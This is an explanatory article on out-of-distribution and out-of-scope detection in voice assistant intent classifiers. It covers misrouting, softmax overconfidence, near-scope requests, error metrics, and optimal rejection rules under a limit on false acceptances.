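# Out-of-distribution detection in intent classifiers: why voice assistants misroute unfamiliar requests, and whether training a rejection head helps

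## How a voice assistant routes a request, and which requests fall outside its label set

A voice assistant is a program, such as Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri or Google Assistant, that carries out spoken requests. The conventional design has at its centre a classifier, a model that assigns each utterance (one spoken request, as transcribed by speech recognition) to an entry in a fixed list called the label set. The entries are either domains, which are broad areas of function such as weather or music, or intents, which are single actions within a domain, such as cancelling a meeting. Few users know what is in the label set, so some of their requests fit none of its entries. These requests are out of scope, but a plain classifier still gives them a label because it cannot output anything else.

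Out-of-distribution detection, in this setting, means spotting requests outside the label set and declining to act on them. In practice, a rule that rejects unsupported requests also rejects some supported ones. Researchers disagree about how to build the rejection component, particularly about whether training it together with the classifier helps.

### From the wake word to the action

*A Scalable Neural Shortlisting-Reranking Approach for Large-Scale Domain Classification* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2018), a paper from Amazon's Alexa group, uses the example request "play michael jackson". The user first says a wake word, here "Alexa", which a small detector picks out of the surrounding sound. A speech recogniser then turns the request into text, and the domain classifier assigns the text to a domain, in this case pop music. That domain has its own intent classifier, which selects the intent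 PlayMusic, and its own slot tagger, which marks the words that supply the details. Here, "michael jackson" fills the slot Singer. With the domain, intent and slot identified, the assistant can start the music.

Versions of this chain are still in use. Schneider, Mercier and colleagues studied a smartwatch assistant for older and chronically ill people in German-speaking countries in *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures* (2026). In 2024 and 2025, the assistant used a Microsoft speech recogniser followed by an intent classifier from Dialogflow, Google's toolkit for building assistants.

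An error at the domain step usually causes errors in the later steps, because those steps are specific to the chosen domain. If the domain classifier sends "play michael jackson" to the video domain, the intent classifier there can choose only among video intents, so it selects SearchActor, and the tagger marks Michael Jackson as the actor. Both components work correctly, but the user gets no music. For this reason, Kim and Kim (2018), in *Joint Learning of Domain Classification and Out-of-Domain Detection with Dynamic Class Weighting*, consider domain errors more critical than intent or slot errors. A slot error can do less harm. In one failure reported in *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures* (Baughan, Mercurio and colleagues, 2023), someone asked for the temperature in Murrieta, California, and heard the temperature in Marietta, Georgia.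 The assistant got the place wrong but still recognized a weather request.

The domain step also gets harder as the label set grows. In the Alexa group's 2018 tests, a fast first classifier ranked the right domain first about 96% of the time with 20 built-in domains, and about 81% of the time with 1,500 domains from outside developers. The intent classifiers in the same work averaged 98%, and the slot taggers averaged 96%. To improve domain selection, the group had the first classifier keep a short list of likely domains. The system ran intent and slot analysis for each, and a second model used the results to make the final choice. The right domain was among the top five about 96% of the time, so the second model could correct many of the first classifier's errors. Reranking doesn't help with a request that none of the 1,500 domains can serve.

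### Speech not meant for the device

Before a voice assistant routes a request, it has to determine whether the speaker was addressing it. Engineers treat this as a separate yes-or-no task, called device-directed speech detection, usually with audio as the main input. Kim, Anjum and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Attention System (SAS)*, point out that the neighbouring components do not settle the question. Voice activity detection registers that someone is speaking, but not whom they are speaking to. A wake word is a better sign, but it can also turn up in ordinary conversation. Sowański and Leszczyński (2026), in *Training Intelligent Voice Assistant Wakeup with Controllable Synthetic Conversations*, therefore add a second step after the wake word to separate commands from unrelated speech.

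The task is hardest when there is no wake word. Alexa's Follow-up Mode lets a user ask about the weather and then say "How about tomorrow?" without repeating "Alexa", so the device has to tell that question from a voice on the television. The speech recogniser's confidence is one useful signal, according to Amazon Science's *How Alexa knows when you're talking to her*. Amazon trained the recogniser on speech directed at the device, so a low-confidence transcription is more likely to come from something else.

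Chi, Pesce and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Knowledge Distillation for Device-Directed Speech Detection*, found it harder to detect whether speech was meant for the device when the user didn't say a full wake phrase. Their best small model had an equal error rate (the error rate at the setting where wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections are equally frequent) of about 1% with a full wake phrase, about 4% with a single wake word, and about 9% for follow-ups with neither. Some sentences are ambiguous without context. For example, "turn that on" could be meant for the device or for someone across the room. When Kim, Anjum and colleagues removed recent interaction history from their detector, its F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) fell from 0.95 to 0.57. The company had built its own test set to include many such ambiguous moments, so the drop may well be smaller in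 an ordinary living room.

These detectors also have false acceptance and false rejection rates, but their errors concern whom the speaker was addressing, while those in intent classification concern whether the request fits the label set. The two tasks overlap in practice because the detectors wrongly accept some speech not meant for the assistant, which then goes to the domain classifier.

### Inputs with no correct label

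The simplest out-of-scope utterance is a sensible request for a function the assistant lacks. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) includes examples such as "how are my sports teams doing" and "create a contact labeled mom". The second is a near-scope utterance, meaning it is close in topic or wording to a supported request, because the same label set includes sending a text to mom. One user of the German health watch asked it for a Roger Whittaker song, but the watch had no music function.

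Not all developers want to reject these requests. Men, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Reject or Not?*, labelled 11,913 utterances from smart-home device logs as "accept" or "reject". They accepted clear commands that their company's appliances cannot yet perform, because the assistant can still give a useful reply, but rejected an order to set the air conditioner to 40 degrees. So the boundary depends partly on whether the assistant explains a rejection or stays silent.

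Abandoned sentences fall outside the label set because they leave no request to serve. In a 2018 blog post quoted by VentureBeat, an Amazon scientist gave the example of a customer thinking out loud, "Oh wait, that's not what I wanted." Kim and Kim's example is "Oh no nothing". Such sentences are difficult to handle because they often contain a valid keyword from before the speaker gave up. A speaker who changes their mind may still make a request that is in scope. One smartwatch user brought up the emergency function, then dropped it and asked for a joke, which was one of the watch's functions.

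Speech meant for another person can look like an ordinary request once transcribed. "Until what time can I call?", from the smartwatch logs, could pass for a phone command. Baughan and colleagues describe a user who asked a coworker on a conference call, "Can you share your screen?", and got an offer of help from the assistant. Unintended speech, including background noise, was the largest group among the distinct utterances that the smartwatch could not classify.

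Studies differ on whether badly misrecognized speech counts as out-of-domain. The smartwatch's recognizer turned "Puls messen" (measure pulse) into "Pultmessen", roughly "desk measuring". Kim and Kim count utterances with severe recognition errors as out-of-domain, and Men and colleagues likewise mark garbled text for rejection. Schneider and colleagues prefer to treat a mistranscribed request as recoverable if the user evidently wanted something the watch could do. The same text can therefore be out of scope in one dataset and in scope in another, depending on whether the annotators label the transcribed words or what the user wanted. This is a reason to be careful when comparing error rates between studies.

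### Misrouted requests and out-of-distribution inputs

The classifier can also send an in-scope utterance to the wrong domain, even though a correct label exists. One of Baughan and colleagues' interviewees usually got directions after saying "Take me home" but occasionally got search results for the phrase. Such errors are more likely when domains overlap. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Large-Scale Domain Classification with Personalized Attention*, counted more than 50 Alexa skills (domains from outside developers) that could handle recipe requests. To the user, a misrouted in-scope request looks much like an out-of-scope request that was wrongly accepted, but the two need different fixes. A better classifier can correct the misrouting, while a rejection step can at best replace the wrong action with a refusal.

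"Out-of-distribution" is the broader statistical term for an input that comes from a different probability distribution than the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) separates covariate shift, where the input looks different but its label still applies, from semantic shift, where the input belongs to a class the model has never seen. Its example of semantic shift is a picture of an airplane given to a model that tells cats from dogs. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) makes nearly the same distinction for text and calls the first kind background shift, as when a model that judges the sentiment of reviews is trained on IMDB and then used on Goodreads.

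Only semantic shift corresponds to being out of scope. A weather request in an unfamiliar dialect may be far from the training data, but it is in scope and the assistant should answer it. Conversely, once a developer has added many out-of-scope examples to the training data, a new utterance of the same sort is no longer out-of-distribution for that model, though it is still out of scope. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) observes that most researchers nonetheless take "out-of-distribution" to mean "outside the label set", which helps explain why papers on intent classification use "OOD" so freely for out-of-scope utterances.

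### Counting the errors

Suppose an assistant receives 10,000 utterances, of which 8,400 are in scope, and handles them as follows. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| | Correct domain | Wrong domain | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In scope | 7,560 | 420 | 420 | 8,400 |
| Out of scope | none exists | 96 | 1,504 | 1,600 |
| All | 7,560 | 516 | 1,924 | 10,000 |

The false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of out-of-scope utterances that the system assigns to a supported domain, here 96 / 1,600, or 6%. The false rejection rate (FRR) is the share of in-scope utterances that it rejects, here 420 / 8,400, or 5%. Overall accuracy is the share of all utterances that the system handles correctly, including the out-of-scope utterances it rejects, here (7,560 + 1,504) / 10,000, or 90.64%.

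Neither FAR nor FRR counts the 420 in-scope utterances that the system accepted but sent to the wrong domain. These make up 81% of the 516 cases in which the assistant does something the user did not ask for. The rest are false acceptances, so reducing FAR to zero would remove fewer than a fifth of the wrong actions. Overall accuracy does include the misrouted requests, but it weights all errors equally.

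### Ways to reject

The simplest way to detect out-of-scope requests is a confidence threshold. The classifier produces a probability for each label, and the system rejects the utterance if the highest one is below a set value. This works with any classifier that outputs probabilities. It needs no out-of-scope examples for training, although a developer will want some to choose a sensible threshold.

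The other methods learn from out-of-scope examples. A reject class is one extra label in the main classifier. Larson and colleagues, for example, had 150 intents and trained a 151st label on out-of-scope queries. A separate detector is a second model that sorts utterances into in scope and out of scope, and only the in-scope ones go on to the classifier. The detector has its own internal representation, the list of numbers a neural network condenses an utterance into.

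A rejection head makes the same two-way decision on top of the classifier's representation. Joint training adjusts that representation for both tasks, in the hope that what the network learns from one will help with the other. Developers can combine these methods. In their 2018 experiment on Alexa data, Kim and Kim gave the shared model a reject class, added a rejection head in some versions, and compared it with a separate detector.

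### What the user gets

After a false acceptance, the assistant answers a question the user didn't ask or takes an action the user didn't want. After a false rejection, it says something like "Sorry, I don't know that", and the user has to rephrase or give up. Larson and colleagues consider false acceptance worse because the response is completely wrong, whereas a fallback message invites another try or explains what the system can do. Schneider and colleagues agree. For their watch, they class misrouting and reactions to unintended speech as high risk, and the rejection of a recoverable request as low risk because it adds only one more turn to the conversation.

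The evidence on user trust is less clear. Baughan and colleagues showed 268 people descriptions of real voice assistant failures and asked how confident they would be in the assistant's ability after each one, from 0 to 100%. Confidence averaged 42% after the assistant had carried out the wrong action and 45% after it had failed to understand a request. Neither differed measurably from the 44% average after it had given plainly incorrect information. Confidence was higher, at 58%, when the assistant had woken up by mistake, which is close to a false acceptance of speech meant for someone else. Participants only imagined these failures, and the wrong actions were mostly responses to supported requests, so the study doesn't directly test how users react when unsupported requests fail. Still, it gives little support to the idea that users don't mind a refusal. One interviewee, whose assistant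 had not understood a question about the distance to Lake Havasu, wondered, "Why do I even use you?" Others stopped using the assistant for the task that had failed, at least for a while.

The stakes of the request also matter. The smartwatch can place emergency calls, and Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that missing one would be highly damaging.

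## Why a classifier gives an unfamiliar request a familiar label

The last layer of a neural intent classifier produces one score for each intent in the label set. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. With K intents and scores s_1 to s_K, the probability of intent k is

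p_k = e^(s_k) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_K))

The probabilities always sum to one, and the formula has no term for "none of these".

If a classifier gives three intents scores of 4, 1 and 0, softmax exponentiates them to about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so the top intent gets a probability of 54.6 / 58.3, or 94%. Scores of 1, −2 and −3 also give the top intent 94%, because the gaps between the scores are the same. If a score reflects how much in the utterance points to an intent, the second utterance gives much weaker grounds for its label, but a confidence threshold treats the two alike. A detector can recover some of the lost information by using the highest raw score instead (4 against 1), a method known as max logit. This method is not entirely reliable, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the training objective does not determine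 what a score of 1 means.

The 94% can be read as a conditional probability, meaning that if the request belongs to one of the listed intents, it very likely belongs to this one. In *Enhancing the Generalization for Intent Classification and Out-of-Domain Detection in SLU*, a Samsung paper on spoken language understanding, Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2021) write this as the probability of the intent divided by the probability that the request is in scope. A request with a 10% chance of being in scope and a 9.4% chance of being a music request would get 94% for music. A classifier trained only on in-scope utterances has no data for estimating the 10%.

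### What training rewards

Training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the correct intent on each example. This favors features that separate the known intents from one another over features that would set a new kind of request apart from all of them. For example, if the label set contains one intent for music and one for alarms, the word "play" separates the two almost perfectly. A classifier that relies on that word may then label "Play chess with me" as a music request.

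Li and colleagues demonstrated the effect with images. They trained a classifier to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The features it computed for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, because distinguishing cats from airplanes and trucks had not required any feature that distinguishes cats from dogs. They tried to detect the dogs by Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from the centre of the nearest known class, adjusted for how much those features normally vary. This gave an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random outside input as more suspicious than a random known one, so 0.5 is chance. A second network, trained only on cars and trucks, was about as confident that dogs were trucks as it was about real trucks.

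### Near-scope requests

Intent classifiers have the same difficulty with near-scope utterances. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021) built two datasets to measure it in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?* The first came from CLINC150, a 150-intent dataset by Larson and colleagues. Its out-of-scope examples are mostly far from any one domain. Of 100 that Zhang and colleagues checked, four were about banking and none about credit cards. They removed five of the 15 intents in each of these two domains, choosing ones that resembled some of the ten they kept. For example, a question about when a bill is due became out of scope, while a question about the amount of the bill remained in scope. The second dataset came from BANKING77, a collection of banking queries sorted into 77 closely related intents. They removed 27 of these intents at random and kept 50.

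They tested five language models pretrained on large amounts of text: BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, ELECTRA and ToD-BERT, which had also trained on task-oriented dialogues. They fine-tuned each on five or ten examples per intent, with no out-of-scope examples, and rejected utterances when the model's confidence fell below a threshold. On separate development data, they chose the threshold that maximised the sum of in-scope accuracy and the share of out-of-scope utterances rejected. The near-scope and general tests each had their own threshold, so the near-scope results already benefit from tuning on near-scope examples. RoBERTa did best overall. Its results with five examples per intent were as follows.

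| Dataset | Out-of-scope utterances | In-scope accuracy | False acceptance rate | Share of rejections that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 banking | General | 83.8% | 3.0% | 92.9% |
| CLINC150 banking | Near-scope | 83.8% | 21.6% | 78.6% |
| CLINC150 credit cards | General | 81.2% | 3.3% | 91.4% |
| CLINC150 credit cards | Near-scope | 64.5% | 13.2% | 63.3% |
| BANKING77 | General | 62.1% | 6.1% | 68.7% |
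| BANKING77 | Near-scope | 43.0% | 16.9% | 46.3% |

The first two rows are the most directly comparable because in-scope accuracy is the same in both. The false acceptance rate was seven times as high for near-scope utterances as for general ones. In the credit-card domain it rose less, but only because the chosen threshold also rejected many more in-scope requests. The same trade-off appeared with ALBERT and ELECTRA on the banking data. They caught slightly more of the near-scope utterances than of the general ones, but their in-scope accuracy was 9 to 11 percentage points lower. With ten examples per intent, RoBERTa still classified only 60% of the in-scope BANKING77 queries correctly in the near-scope test and wrongly accepted 21% of the near-scope ones. ToD-BERT's extra training on dialogues did not give it an advantage.

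The confidence scores explain these results. Near-scope utterances scored higher than general out-of-scope ones, and their scores were close to or overlapped with those of supported requests. More training data did not remove the overlap. When Zhang and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the full training set, its confidence on near-scope utterances rose. The model usually confused a removed intent with one or two particular intents that remained.

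Shared words cannot fully explain why the model confuses two intents, although the evidence for this is imperfect. The examples for a bill's due date and for its amount share the words "bill", "pay", "need", "know" and "due". For the most confused pairs, the researchers replaced the five most frequent shared words with blanks, and the model still misclassified most of the pairs. It assigned one request to improve a credit score, reduced to "i'd … to make my … … better", to the intent for changing a credit limit with 86% confidence. However, a sentence full of blanks is itself unlike anything in the fine-tuning data, so the 86% may be another case of misplaced confidence on an unfamiliar input. The remaining words also carry some meaning, and "make … better" does suggest that the speaker wants something changed.

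### Inputs far from the training data

A near-scope request lies close to the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, in the limit, a common kind of network becomes more confident as inputs move away from that data. These networks are built from ReLUs, units that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input, s_k = v_k · x + a_k.

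When an input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, αx eventually enters a region that it never leaves, because the regions are convex and finite in number. There, each score is α(v_k · x) + a_k, so the gap between the top score and any other grows linearly with α. Softmax depends only on these gaps. If the scores start at 4, 1 and 0 and the constants a_k are zero, doubling the input gives 8, 2 and 0, and the top probability rises from 94% to 99.7%. Tripling it gives 99.99%. The theorem states that the probability of some class approaches 1 for almost every starting input, provided that no two classes have identical weights v_k in the outer region. Hein and colleagues consider that condition very weak for a normally trained network.

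With temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all scores by a constant before softmax, confidence still approaches 1, but farther from the training data. The theorem doesn't determine which class gets the highest score, so in a network with a trained reject class, it could be the reject class. The behaviour depends on the architecture. Hein and colleagues proved that radial basis function networks, whose scores fade with distance from the training points, give nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from those points. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) showed for two-class networks that replacing fixed weights with a probability distribution over weights keeps confidence far from the training data below a limit that is less than 1.

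In experiments on four image datasets, Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until ordinary networks were 99.9% confident in a class. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for the other three. After they clipped the scaled images to valid pixel values, the networks still classified at least 98.7% of them with more than 95% confidence.

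The paper includes no text experiments, and the theorem applies poorly to text. It requires inputs that can grow without bound, which even images can't do. An utterance is a short sequence of words from a fixed vocabulary, so it can't be scaled up indefinitely. BERT and similar models also rescale their internal values at every layer and use smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs. The theorem does refute the general idea that a neural network's confidence drops on unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't explain why a classifier mistakes a question about a due date for one about an amount.

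### Missing familiar features

Confidence thresholds catch many out-of-scope inputs, and the familiarity hypothesis from computer vision may explain why. Under this hypothesis, a detector based on the classifier's scores works mainly because a new object lacks features the network has learned, and hardly at all because the network detects new features. Each score is a weighted sum of features. An unfamiliar object activates fewer of the features that count towards any known class, so the highest score drops.

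The two researchers who proposed the hypothesis supported it by measuring feature activity. In a network trained on six classes of small photographs, pictures from those classes strongly activated about ten features on average, while pictures from four new classes strongly activated about six. The researchers also blurred the main object in each picture to find out which features of another network depended on it. Weaker activation of those features accounted for most of the drop in that network's top score on new objects.

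They also tested three predictions. If detection relies on familiar features, hiding part of a known object should make it look new, and blurring the known objects did lower AUROC from 0.67 to 0.54. Training on more classes should produce more informative features and so improve detection, and adding 80 classes to a network with ten known ones raised AUROC from 0.76 to 0.89. They also predicted that max logit, which uses only the features relevant to each class, would beat Mahalanobis distance, which uses them all. It did so by a wide margin on every dataset they tried, for example 0.88 against 0.60.

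That last result has not held up as a general rule. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a newer image benchmark, variants of the Mahalanobis method were the best of 21 detectors for six of eight classifiers, though by small margins. The other two predictions are unaffected. The choice of detector may also matter little on hard cases. In the same benchmark, every combination of classifier and detector accepted most of the outside images at a threshold that accepted 95% of the known ones.

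The hypothesis implies that a detector will miss a new object if a familiar one appears beside it. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for a related failure, in which a classifier confidently mistakes a new category for a very similar known one. Near-scope requests seem to cause the same error in text classifiers, but the researchers who proposed the hypothesis tested it only on images. The blanking experiment on banking requests comes closest to testing it on text, and its result is ambiguous. If the hypothesis holds, removing familiar words should have lowered the raw scores, yet confidence often stayed high. But the experiment measured confidence with softmax probabilities, which depend only on the gaps between raw scores, so the raw scores may well have dropped together without lowering confidence.

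### Speech, short requests and real products

Speech recognition can remove the familiar part of a request or add one the speaker never said. The smartwatch's "Pultmessen" had lost "Puls", the word that identified a supported function. If a recogniser transcribes "whether" as "weather" in "tell me whether the shop is open", it adds a forecast keyword to a question about opening hours. Because the text classifier cannot detect these errors from the transcript, some rejection modules also use features from the speech recogniser.

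Such errors do more harm in short utterances. In a two-word command, one wrong word is half of the evidence, and there is little context to correct it. A classifier can need context even when the transcription is perfect. *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* (Qian, Qi and colleagues, 2023) describes a shop assistant whose designer has listed "galaxy" as a synonym for "cell phone". A sentence about gas, dust and stars contains the word but is not about phones. A question about the latest Galaxy model is about phones, but it falls outside what this assistant supports. A customer who says only "galaxy" could mean either of these, or could want to buy a Galaxy phone.

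Qian and colleagues work on an IBM platform that more than 10,000 customers use to build chatbots. The input is typed and contains misspellings and slang instead of speech recognition errors, but their account of overlapping intents also applies to speech. In one of their examples, a chatbot has one intent for retirement accounts and another for reaching a human agent. "I need to talk to a agent about my retirement account" is in scope but fits both intents, so they may get similar probabilities. With scores of 4, 4 and 0, softmax gives the two leading intents just under 50% each. A threshold of 70% would reject this request and accept the one with scores of 1, −2 and −3, even though the rejected request has a highest score of 4 and the accepted one only 1.

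Users also make near-scope requests when a product has gaps, such as a timer they can start but not pause. On the IBM platform, supported and unsupported requests often come from the same business domain, and the designers expect the assistant to tell them apart. Zhang and colleagues' banking data, with its deliberately awkward boundaries, may therefore be closer to the requests deployed systems receive than a test made of random, unrelated questions.

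### Tuning a detector to the examples at hand

Nobody can collect a representative set of out-of-scope examples, which limits the natural remedy of training or tuning the detector on them. Shen and colleagues point out that people can combine words into endlessly many requests, and that a detector trained on an arbitrary selection may not generalise to the rest. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, proved that no method can guarantee better than random performance without assumptions about which outside inputs matter. Roughly speaking, for any detector, there is some conceivable source of outside inputs that produces only inputs the detector accepts.

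Li and colleagues go further and argue that the usual detectors measure something other than whether an input came from a different distribution. A confidence threshold measures doubt about which known label is correct, and a distance-based detector measures how unusual the learned features are. The classifier had low confidence on the retirement-account request, which was in scope, and high confidence on the due-date question, which was not. In Li and colleagues' tests on 14 image models, thresholds that accepted 95% of known images also accepted more than 60% of outside images on average.

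To find out how much of the error was avoidable, they trained a simple classifier on the features of both known and outside images, information that ordinary detectors lack. It still made mistakes on the harder datasets, so the features did not fully separate the two groups. Where the features contained the necessary information, the detector could not identify which ones to use. Choosing the best set of features with hindsight improved the Mahalanobis method by more than 10 percentage points of AUROC on average. But in the transfer test they report, the best choice for one collection of outside images made detection worse on others.

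Their evidence from language is weaker. They took a model trained on text from many genres to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested it on sentence pairs based on image captions. At the threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pairs, it also accepted about 95% of the caption pairs, so it told the two apart no better than chance. But the caption pairs have the same three labels as the training data, so they are in scope and a system should accept them.

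Li and colleagues also tried adding a reject class. They trained an image model on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The model recognised bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes. Hein and colleagues had found something similar when they trained networks to give low confidence on noise. The average confidence of a network trained on ten kinds of object fell from 80% to 26% on pictures of house numbers, but stayed at 76% on photographs of other kinds of object.

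Training on outside examples can also do harm. When Li and colleagues trained a network to give low-confidence predictions on a broad set of outside images, it got better at detecting most new classes, but its accuracy on altered or differently sourced pictures of the known classes fell by more than 10%. A voice assistant trained this way might similarly start rejecting supported requests in unfamiliar wording.

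Later work has mostly supported the argument. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) reports that a detector's performance can vary significantly with the outside dataset its developers use to tune it. The paper proposes a way to tune with the training data alone, which improved detectors with many adjustable parameters and did about as well as existing methods on simpler ones. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) replies directly to Li and colleagues but calls the two findings complementary. Balachandran shows that some apparent failures come from faulty tests. One detector scored an AUROC of 0.326, worse than chance, because the supposedly new class had been in its training data. With that class removed from training, it scored 0.911.

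Correcting the tests did not close the gap. Balachandran fine-tuned RoBERTa on posts from online newsgroups and held out the group on Macintosh hardware. Detectors built only from the known groups scored between 0.51 and 0.60 on the new one, while a simple classifier trained on labelled examples of both reached 0.88. The information was there, but using it required examples of the class the detector was supposed to discover. Developers of assistants seldom have such examples in advance. According to Qian and colleagues, designers on the IBM platform often supply no out-of-scope examples, and when they do, a reject class tends to overfit to those examples.

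## The best rejection rule under a limit on false acceptances, and how the trade-off is measured

An assistant that refuses everything has no false acceptances, so a developer needs a goal that also values the requests the assistant serves. For Alexa, Kim and Kim maximize overall accuracy, which includes correct rejections, while keeping the false acceptance rate (FAR) at or below a limit T that the developer sets in advance, such as 6%. This problem has an exact solution when the probabilities are known. In practice they never are, but the solution shows what a trained system should approximate and which common methods optimize something else.

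### The solution for known probabilities

For an utterance x, let p(k|x) be the probability that domain k is the right one, and p(o|x) the probability that x is out of scope. Let P(o) be the share of all traffic that is out of scope. If the system accepts x, it should pick the domain with the highest p(k|x), and that probability is the expected gain in accuracy. If it rejects x, the expected gain is p(o|x). Without a limit on false acceptances, it should accept x whenever the highest p(k|x) is greater than p(o|x).

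The limit makes acceptance more expensive. Each time x occurs and the system accepts it, the expected contribution to the FAR is proportional to p(o|x)/P(o), because the FAR has only the out-of-scope utterances in its denominator. The standard method for such problems, Lagrange multipliers, puts a price m on each unit of FAR and raises the price until the system meets the limit. Accepting x is then worth p(k|x) − m · p(o|x)/P(o), while rejecting it is still worth p(o|x). So the best rule is to accept only if

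p(k|x) > (1 + m/P(o)) · p(o|x)

If the system meets the limit anyway, m is zero. Otherwise, m is the rate at which accuracy would rise as the limit is loosened. Suppose allowing one more percentage point of FAR would raise accuracy by 0.4 points, and 16% of the traffic is out of scope. Then m is 0.4, the factor is 1 + 0.4/0.16 = 3.5, and the system should act only when the request is more than 3.5 times as likely to belong to the most likely domain as to none.

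### Chow's rule and Neyman-Pearson classification

The rule combines two older ideas. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) traces the formal study of rejection to papers by Chow from 1957 and 1970. In his cost-based problem, every input belongs to a known class, but the classifier may decline to answer at a fixed cost. It should decline when the probability of an error exceeds the cost of declining divided by the cost of an error. If declining is 30% as bad as a wrong answer, the classifier should answer only when it is more than 70% sure. Chow's rule is therefore a confidence threshold. If the costs are unknown, a developer can instead set a maximum error rate among accepted inputs and accept as many inputs as possible within that limit. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) also analyses this alternative.

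Neyman-Pearson classification applies to two classes whose errors differ in importance. It keeps the rate of the more serious error below a limit and minimizes the other. When the probabilities are known, the best method is to set a cut-off on the ratio of the input's likelihoods under the two classes. An assistant with a single domain would face exactly this problem, with false acceptance as the more serious error. With many domains, p(k|x) is the probability of the best domain alone, so the rule requires stronger evidence that a request is in scope when the system is unsure which domain should handle it.

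*Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023) proves that the best rule has the same form whether the developer sets penalties, limits on the two error rates, or limits on precision and recall. The system should reject a request when r(x) + μ · g(x) exceeds a cut-off. r(x) is the chance that the best domain is wrong, given that the request is in scope, and g(x) is how much more likely the utterance is among out-of-scope requests than among in-scope ones. The constant μ sets the weight of g(x) relative to r(x).

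Dividing the accuracy rule by the probability that x is in scope gives this formula with a cut-off of 1. Since r(x) is always below 1, doubt between two supported domains is never enough to cause a rejection. This follows from using accuracy as the goal, which counts a refused in-scope request and a misrouted one as equally bad. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) derives a similar formula, which reduces to Chow's rule when accepting out-of-scope inputs carries no penalty, and to the ratio test when misrouting carries no penalty.

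A rule that just meets its FAR limit also stays optimal when the proportion of out-of-scope traffic changes. It correctly rejects a fixed share of out-of-scope utterances, 1 − T, so only in-scope accuracy is left to maximize, and P(o) doesn't affect which rule is best. A rule that minimizes total errors has to change when the proportion changes. In an example from *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018), a Neyman-Pearson rule kept the rate of the serious error at 5% when the other class became twice as common as the protected one. Under the rule with the fewest total errors, it reached 25.7%.

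### Class weights give a ratio rule, and a threshold does not

A network cannot train directly on the FAR, which changes in jumps as utterances cross the decision boundary. Kim and Kim train on a weighted loss instead, with weight L on out-of-scope examples and 2 − L on the others. In a classifier with a reject class, the weighted loss is lowest when the output for domain k is proportional to (2 − L) · p(k|x) and the output for the reject class is proportional to L · p(o|x). The classifier then accepts if

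p(k|x) > L/(2 − L) · p(o|x)

This is the optimal rule with L/(2 − L) as the factor. Equal weights (L = 1) give a factor of 1, and a factor of 3.5 needs an L of about 1.56. Kim and Kim find L by adjusting it during training until the measured FAR meets the target, not by calculating it.

The share of out-of-scope utterances in the training data also acts as a weight. In Kim and Kim's set of 21 Alexa domains, 26% of the training utterances were out of scope, compared with 16% of the test utterances. If the training and test data contain the same kinds of request, equal weights already multiply the odds of "out of scope" by about 1.9 relative to the test traffic.

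A confidence threshold and the weighted classifier can make opposite decisions. Suppose "play Frozen" gets a probability of 0.45 for music (the soundtrack), 0.45 for video (the film) and 0.10 for out of scope. A threshold of 0.5 rejects it because neither domain reaches 0.5. The weighted classifier rejects it only if the factor exceeds 0.45/0.10 = 4.5, which requires L above 1.64. If "play chess with me" gets 0.55 for music, 0.42 for out of scope and 0.03 spread over other domains, the threshold accepts it, but the weighted classifier rejects it once L exceeds 1.13.

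Moving the threshold does not help, because any threshold either rejects both the chess request and "play Frozen" or accepts both.

The contrast is sharper for a classifier that has never seen out-of-scope examples. It would assign the music intent a probability of 50% for "play Frozen" and 95% for the chess request. Narasimhan and colleagues use a case like "play Frozen" to show that a confidence threshold can be arbitrarily far from optimal, because the classifier's confidence stays at 50% however likely the request is to be out of scope.

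Still, the threshold is the right rule for a different goal. If all wrong actions are equally bad, and every refusal is half as bad as a wrong action, even when the assistant could not have done what was asked, then the system should act only when its chance of being right is above 0.5. Rejecting "play Frozen" is sensible under those assumptions, but under the accuracy goal it lowers the chance of being right from 45% to 10%.

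### How closely trained networks follow the rule

The match between class weights and the ratio rule holds for a model that has unlimited data and reaches the lowest possible loss. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) gives the same caution about its own equivalence proofs, because real training can approach the ideal solution extremely slowly and each method has its own biases. The out-of-scope examples may also be unrepresentative, in which case the network learns p(o|x) for the wrong traffic.

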